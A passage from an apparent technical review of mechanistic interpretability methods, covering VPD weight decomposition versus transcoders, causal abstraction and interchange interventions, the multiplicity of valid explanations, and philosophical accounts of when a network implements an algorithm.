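| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Better than the manual edit | Worse than the manual edit |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Better than the manual edit | Better than the manual edit |

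The manual edit therefore makes most sense when training examples are scarce, and the researchers admit that they picked a favourable task. The edit is evidence that the piece's read direction identifies the start of an emoticon. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally chooses the next character, because the other five pieces remained in place and the new output could have overpowered them.

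### Comparison with transcoders

VPD avoids the mismatch between a model and its transcoder because every combination of VPD's components is a possible setting of the model's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing all four MLPs at once. With each method's standard training, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, and this held for all three ways of counting those units.

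This comparison favours VPD, because its training rewards a correct final output while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. In one setting, the best transcoders, with an average of 16 active features, raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

Those transcoders were trained with each layer reading the original model's activations. When each layer read activations that contained the errors of earlier replacements, the increase rose to between 2.9 and 3.5. For VPD, it stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 either way. The transcoders had evidently adapted to their training conditions in ways that did not generalize, so although they were more accurate than VPD under those conditions, they were a less reliable guide to what the MLPs compute.

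Transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones as their capacity grows. When the researchers varied VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above), whereas the transcoders used nearly all their extra features. When features were matched between a small and a large per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of those in the small one had several counterparts in the large one, compared with 2.7 per cent for VPD's smallest and largest versions.

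The constant number of pieces is the better evidence, because VPD's pieces rarely resemble those of another run even when only the random starting point differs. Across such runs, the average similarity between a write direction and its closest match was 0.48, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with standard training. VPD finds different pieces each time, though a similar number of them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the problem that Chen and colleagues found with edges would also apply to weights.

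### Grouping the pieces into components

Bushnaq and colleagues group the pieces by looking for the arrangement with the lowest total cost

Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i),

where k is the number of groups, s_i is how often inputs need group i, and r_i is the number of pieces in it. The first term is the cost of naming a group and the second the cost of describing its contents. If inputs always need two pieces together, merging them saves one name each time. If inputs often need only one, merging adds the cost of describing the other for no reason.

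The method counts pieces as belonging together only when they are important at the same position. In an induction circuit, the query acts at the current token and the key at an earlier one, so the method could miss their connection. The researchers also did not tune α carefully, and they mostly interpreted single pieces.

A later test supports the basic idea of grouping pieces by when inputs need them. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures of which pieces belong together, using 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. The measure based on shared importance scored 0.99, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect grouping. A cruder version scored 0.76. It counts a piece as needed whenever its importance exceeds 0.01, the default threshold in Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Mayner had predicted that a measure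 based on the pieces' effects on the output would do best, but it scored −0.01.

Mayner also tested groups in the 67-million-parameter model, where nobody knows the true mechanisms. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups based on shared importance restored 99.9 per cent of the support for "her" lost when every group was off. Groups from two alternative measures restored almost none. Goodfire hosts the study, so it isn't clearly independent. The study also tests how to group the pieces rather than whether they are the right ones. On another set of artificial decompositions, shared importance did no better than chance.

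Shared importance is also little help in separating mechanisms that are always active. A reader of the researchers' post argued that the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can find such circuits, as it did with attention to the previous token, but would have trouble separating several in the same layer if every token used them all.

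Even correctly grouped components would not yet amount to an algorithm, because nobody can compute the model's output from an attribution graph alone. Researchers would also need to describe how several components jointly determine the value of each MLP neuron. In a rough first measurement, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most pairs of components in the first MLP interact little, except for pairs in the same group and a few components that interact with almost everything. The second MLP had many more interactions, which they think may mean the decomposition went wrong in that layer.

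## When a subgraph counts as implementing an algorithm

Researchers make two different claims about circuits. The first is that a subgraph is responsible for a behaviour, meaning the behaviour persists when they ablate everything else and degrades when they ablate the subgraph. The second is that the subgraph implements a stated algorithm, meaning its parts carry out the algorithm's steps. Faithfulness, minimality and completeness test only the first claim, so a circuit can pass all three tests without anyone knowing what it computes.

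Showing that a subgraph is responsible for a behaviour doesn't show which algorithm it implements, because different algorithms can give the same outputs. The network that finds the largest of three numbers computes max(a, b) first, but it would be equally responsible for the behaviour if it computed max(b, c) first. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that the field lacks a solid theory of how a model's components together implement algorithms. Causal abstraction is an attempt to supply one.

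### Swapping the value of a variable

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when changes to the algorithm's variables match changes to the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present causal abstraction as a safeguard against "just-so" stories, plausible accounts unrelated to the model's internal workings.

To test whether a subgraph implements an algorithm, a researcher first writes the algorithm as a set of variables. For the running maximum, these are M = max(a, b) and the answer, max(M, c). The researcher then proposes a part of the network for each variable, such as the node m for M. The test is an interchange intervention, which runs on one input, the base, but sets a variable to the value it has on a second input, the source. In the network this is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm now predicts what the output should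 be.

| Base | Source | Network with m from the source | Prediction if m is max(a, b) | Prediction if m is max(b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 4) | (7, 5, 4) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| (7, 5, 4) | (3, 5, 4) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| (3, 5, 9) | (7, 5, 4) | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| (3, 5, 4) | (4, 8, 1) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. It is 100 per cent for the running maximum and 25 per cent for the rival. The rival's one success comes from a swap where both algorithms predict the same output, so the choice of inputs affects the score.

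The rival still fails if max(b, c) is assumed to be somewhere else in the network. In the first row, moving u, m, v or any combination of them gives 7, but the rival requires 5, so no set of internal nodes can serve as max(b, c).

The same test distinguishes implementing a step of the algorithm from being partly responsible for the behaviour. Ablating u makes the answer wrong on (7, 5, 4), so u is partly responsible, but it does not carry max(a, b). In the last row, u is zero on both inputs, so moving u instead of m leaves the output at 5. If u carried max(a, b), the output would be 8.

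Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is a change to the network. The function ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables. Running the changed network and translating its values with τ must give the same result as translating the change with ω and running the changed algorithm.

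This condition also determines when nesting is legitimate. A researcher can draw the nodes that lead to m as one box marked "max" because any value placed at m has the effect the larger algorithm predicts.

Trained networks seldom satisfy the condition exactly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. An early example, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), examines whether a network that adds three numbers first computes the sum of two of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same task to compare five hypotheses about each layer of GPT-2 small: the model has added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. Such hypotheses may match the model on only some of the swaps, which leaves open what the model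 does on the others.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

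In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they start with an algorithm and search the network for its variables, usually with interchange interventions.

| | Where-then-what | What-then-where |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The circuit gives the network's answers alone, and each neuron's value fits a logic gate | Every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts |
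| Explanations of the XOR network | 85 circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each | 159 placements of two algorithms |
| Median number in networks with 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number in networks with 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The two algorithms were "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Both fitted the XOR network perfectly. Most of the 159 placements therefore differ only in where they put an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues still count these explanations as incompatible because they assign the same step to different neurons.

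One circuit can have many interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of them are 1. It is an OR gate if every value above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. The interpretation must also be consistent, meaning that applying each gate to the labels of the neurons before it gives the right label. This requirement rules out many combinations, but it still left hundreds of interpretations per circuit in this network.

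The XOR task makes the problem worse because, apart from noise, it has only four different inputs, which provide little evidence to separate one gate from another. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though with no clear further drop beyond four gates. Less than 2 per cent of the networks of varying size had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. The rival circuits for the name task in GPT-2 suggest that language models have the same problem.

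Méloux and colleagues don't require explanations to be unique. Several may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network, and they recommend stating an explanation's purpose openly. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help those who do want a unique explanation, since a very different one might need only one more node. They suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out and checking each explanation against several criteria.

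The pragmatic answer is more useful for engineering than for algorithmic interpretation. Someone who asks which algorithm a network uses learns little from a list of thousands of algorithms, even if each one predicts the network's output.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

So far each variable has corresponded to its own set of neurons, but trained networks often spread variables over overlapping sets. Suppose one neuron has the value p + q and another p − q. Swapping either neuron changes both p and q. The neurons' sum is 2p and their difference is 2q, so a researcher can convert the neurons' values to the sum and difference, swap one of these and convert back.

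Geiger's group studied a network trained on a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct output is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers could not find neurons that carried the two within-pair comparisons, but they found directions that did after rotating the space of a layer's activations. A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until swaps have the predicted effects.

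A rotation is a fairly simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
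- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces distinct activations, the map can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's variables and store each one in a separate coordinate. If someone then swaps one of those variables, the reverse map can return activations that make the rest of the network produce the answer the algorithm would give. The algorithm is then in the map, and the network provides only a code for the input and a way to produce each output.

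The result does not apply to the max-of-three network because the network breaks the second assumption. After its first ReLU, the network holds the same values for (2, 5, 1) and (3, 5, 1), with b at 5, u at 0 and c at 1. If a swap sets the rival algorithm's max(b, c) to 1, the rival predicts 2 for the first input and 3 for the second. The network must give the same answer for both, however complex the map is. Discarding information can therefore rule out an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues argue that large models discard little, and prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption if their numbers have unlimited precision.

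Their experiments show that such maps, which the theorem proves exist, can also be learned. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simplified algorithm for the name task. The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, which determines the next name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

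Weaker maps gave more sensible results. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map did so only once the model was fully trained. On the task with two pairs, linear maps worked less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the comparisons happen early. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

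The fit failed for one proposed algorithm for the two-pairs task, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too weak, because the first object's identity does seem to be present in the activations.

Researchers can restrict the maps in three ways. They can allow only linear maps if they have reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. They can report how accuracy rises with the map's complexity instead of giving a single score. They can also test the map on new kinds of input. The non-linear map for the name task failed on test sentences whose names did not occur in the training sentences, which suggests that it had memorised names.

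The last test seems the most useful, because it exposes a bad map without assuming how networks store information. Even a linear map may learn part of the task, since Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A linear map can also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its magnitude to store the symbol's position, which no rotation would separate.

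### Axioms for every step

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal standard that covers the intermediate steps as well as the output. A researcher divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps, then supplies one function that translates activations into the algorithm's values and another that translates those values back into activations. Four axioms must then hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

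| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The algorithm's value after running from the start to step i, and the network's translated value there |
| Component equivalence | The same two values, when step i of the algorithm starts from the network's own translated value |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's output before and after the algorithm replaces all steps up to i |
| Component replaceability | The network's output before and after the algorithm replaces step i alone |

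The prefix axioms matter when circuits combine in series. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, every step passes a test with ε set to 1 per cent, but the whole chain could be wrong on up to 10 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence for modular addition resembles the two component axioms. That evidence does not include the prefix tests, so it does not show how much errors build up across steps.

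They applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x or not y", and up to five variables. The transformer was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas. Its first layer gathers each clause into one position, and its second evaluates the formula under different assignments of true and false to the variables. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so it is feasible to try them all.

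Palumbo and colleagues regard the four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The axioms do not limit how complex the translations may be, so the problem that Sutter and colleagues found could recur. The axioms also compare values that arise on ordinary inputs, whereas an interchange intervention can create combinations of values that no single input would produce.

### Whether two networks share an algorithm

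Determining whether two networks use the same algorithm may be easier than identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition avoids choosing among the many explanations of a single network.

The test first makes variants of each network by changing only components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm the same. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If networks 1 and 2 use different algorithms, a variant of network 1 should resemble network 1 more than network 2 does. If they use the same algorithm, either the variant or network 2 could be closer to network 1. The score, called congruity, is 1 when the variant is closer half the time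 and 0 when it is always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on networks with known algorithms. They hand-coded six ways to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 variants of each. Four methods sort the list and two count its elements. Variants of the same method had high congruity with each other. Pairs of different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting method averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

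On the name task, average congruity was at least 0.73 within each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. If the pattern holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to learn how one with 2.8 billion performs the task. Some exceptions remain unexplained, such as the raised congruity between the 160-million-parameter Pythia and GPT-2 Medium. The method also requires a reliable circuit to start from, because a change to a part of the mechanism that the circuit leaves out could alter the algorithm. Since the method compares activations linearly, it relies on a version of the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

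### Several mechanisms within one task

All these tests start with a set of inputs, and one algorithm may not cover all of them. Rai and colleagues looked for such cases in four tasks: choosing names, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. They compared 136 pairs of prompt variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. All nine pairs for repeated sequences were among the 43, so that task showed no sign of separate mechanisms. By contrast, in Qwen2.5-7B a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

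Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups prompts before the usual search. In the version they tested, a scoring method estimates how much each edge contributes on each prompt, and a clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar scores. The researchers then find a separate circuit for each group, so prompts no longer have to share a circuit just because they belong to the same named task.

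The grouping method recovered the clearest differences. When prompts came from different tasks, every group contained only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, the method mostly kept the two variants apart. However, the groups' circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four pairs, and random groups showed some division in two. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random groups. Rai and colleagues therefore treat its groups as hypotheses.

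One-way transfer is especially hard to interpret because one variant's mechanism may be nested inside the other's, or the two may be separate mechanisms that share some edges. Interchange interventions could help distinguish these cases, but only after someone proposes an algorithm for each group.

### Philosophical accounts of implementation

Before neural network interpretability existed, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementation requires only some mapping from a system's states to a computation's states, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the computation's state must be split into components, each corresponding to its own part of the system, and that the causal relations between the parts must match those between the components. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a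 stronger challenge than Putnam and Searle's argument because its mappings also meet the causal requirement.

Geiger and colleagues accept the result and conclude that implementation, in a minimal sense, is easy to achieve. Their example is a circuit for the two-pairs task that computes the answer from all four inputs in one step. It also compares the first pair, but never uses the result. The second comparison can still be recovered by checking whether the answer agrees with the first comparison. A translation that does this makes the algorithm with two separate comparisons an abstraction of the circuit. However, changing the first comparison in the algorithm then corresponds to rewriting the function that computes the circuit's answer, which is a much bigger change than altering a stored value.

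In their view, the circuit does implement the algorithm, because the translation gives exact control over it, but the algorithm explains little. A good explanation should let us predict what happens on new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by making two comparisons, the child should also succeed with arrows after learning to tell up from down. The mapping must therefore use parts that the system would use for new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which locating variables with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

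This makes the quality of an algorithmic explanation depend partly on what people want to predict. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make it depend more on the network itself. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. The enumerated XOR networks are a problem for this position, because thousands of incompatible explanations passed the usual tests. A defender could answer that the tests were too weak to identify the right one.

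Most of this work assumes that a network that computes 2x + 2 by doubling first must have a part for 2x, and that one that computes 2(x + 1) by adding first must have a part for x + 1. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, questions this assumption and doubts that such parts are common, since researchers have found them for only a handful of circuits, tasks and networks. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that neural networks do not implement algorithms at all. Others look only at inputs and outputs, which makes 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) indistinguishable.

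Morrison proposes identifying a network's algorithm by which new functions it learns quickly. A network that computes 2x + 2 needs one adjustment to reach 4x + 2 and two to reach 4x + 4. For a network that computes 2(x + 1), 4x + 4 takes one adjustment, because it equals 4(x + 1), and 4x + 2 takes two. Morrison trained two small networks on the same examples from different random starting weights, then retrained them on new functions. The first learned 4x + 4 and similar functions faster, and the second learned 4x + 2 and similar functions faster. Morrison concludes that the first network does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the second does not implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2.

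The first network's result is more informative. The outputs of 4x + 4 are further from those of 2x + 2 than the outputs of 4x + 2 are, so if the result depended only on the size of the change, the order would be the opposite. The size of the change could explain the second network's result.

Under Morrison's proposal, a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and training data, a drawback Morrison accepts. Two copies of a network with identical weights would have the same causal abstractions, but on Morrison's definition they could implement different algorithms if different learning rules would adjust their weights.
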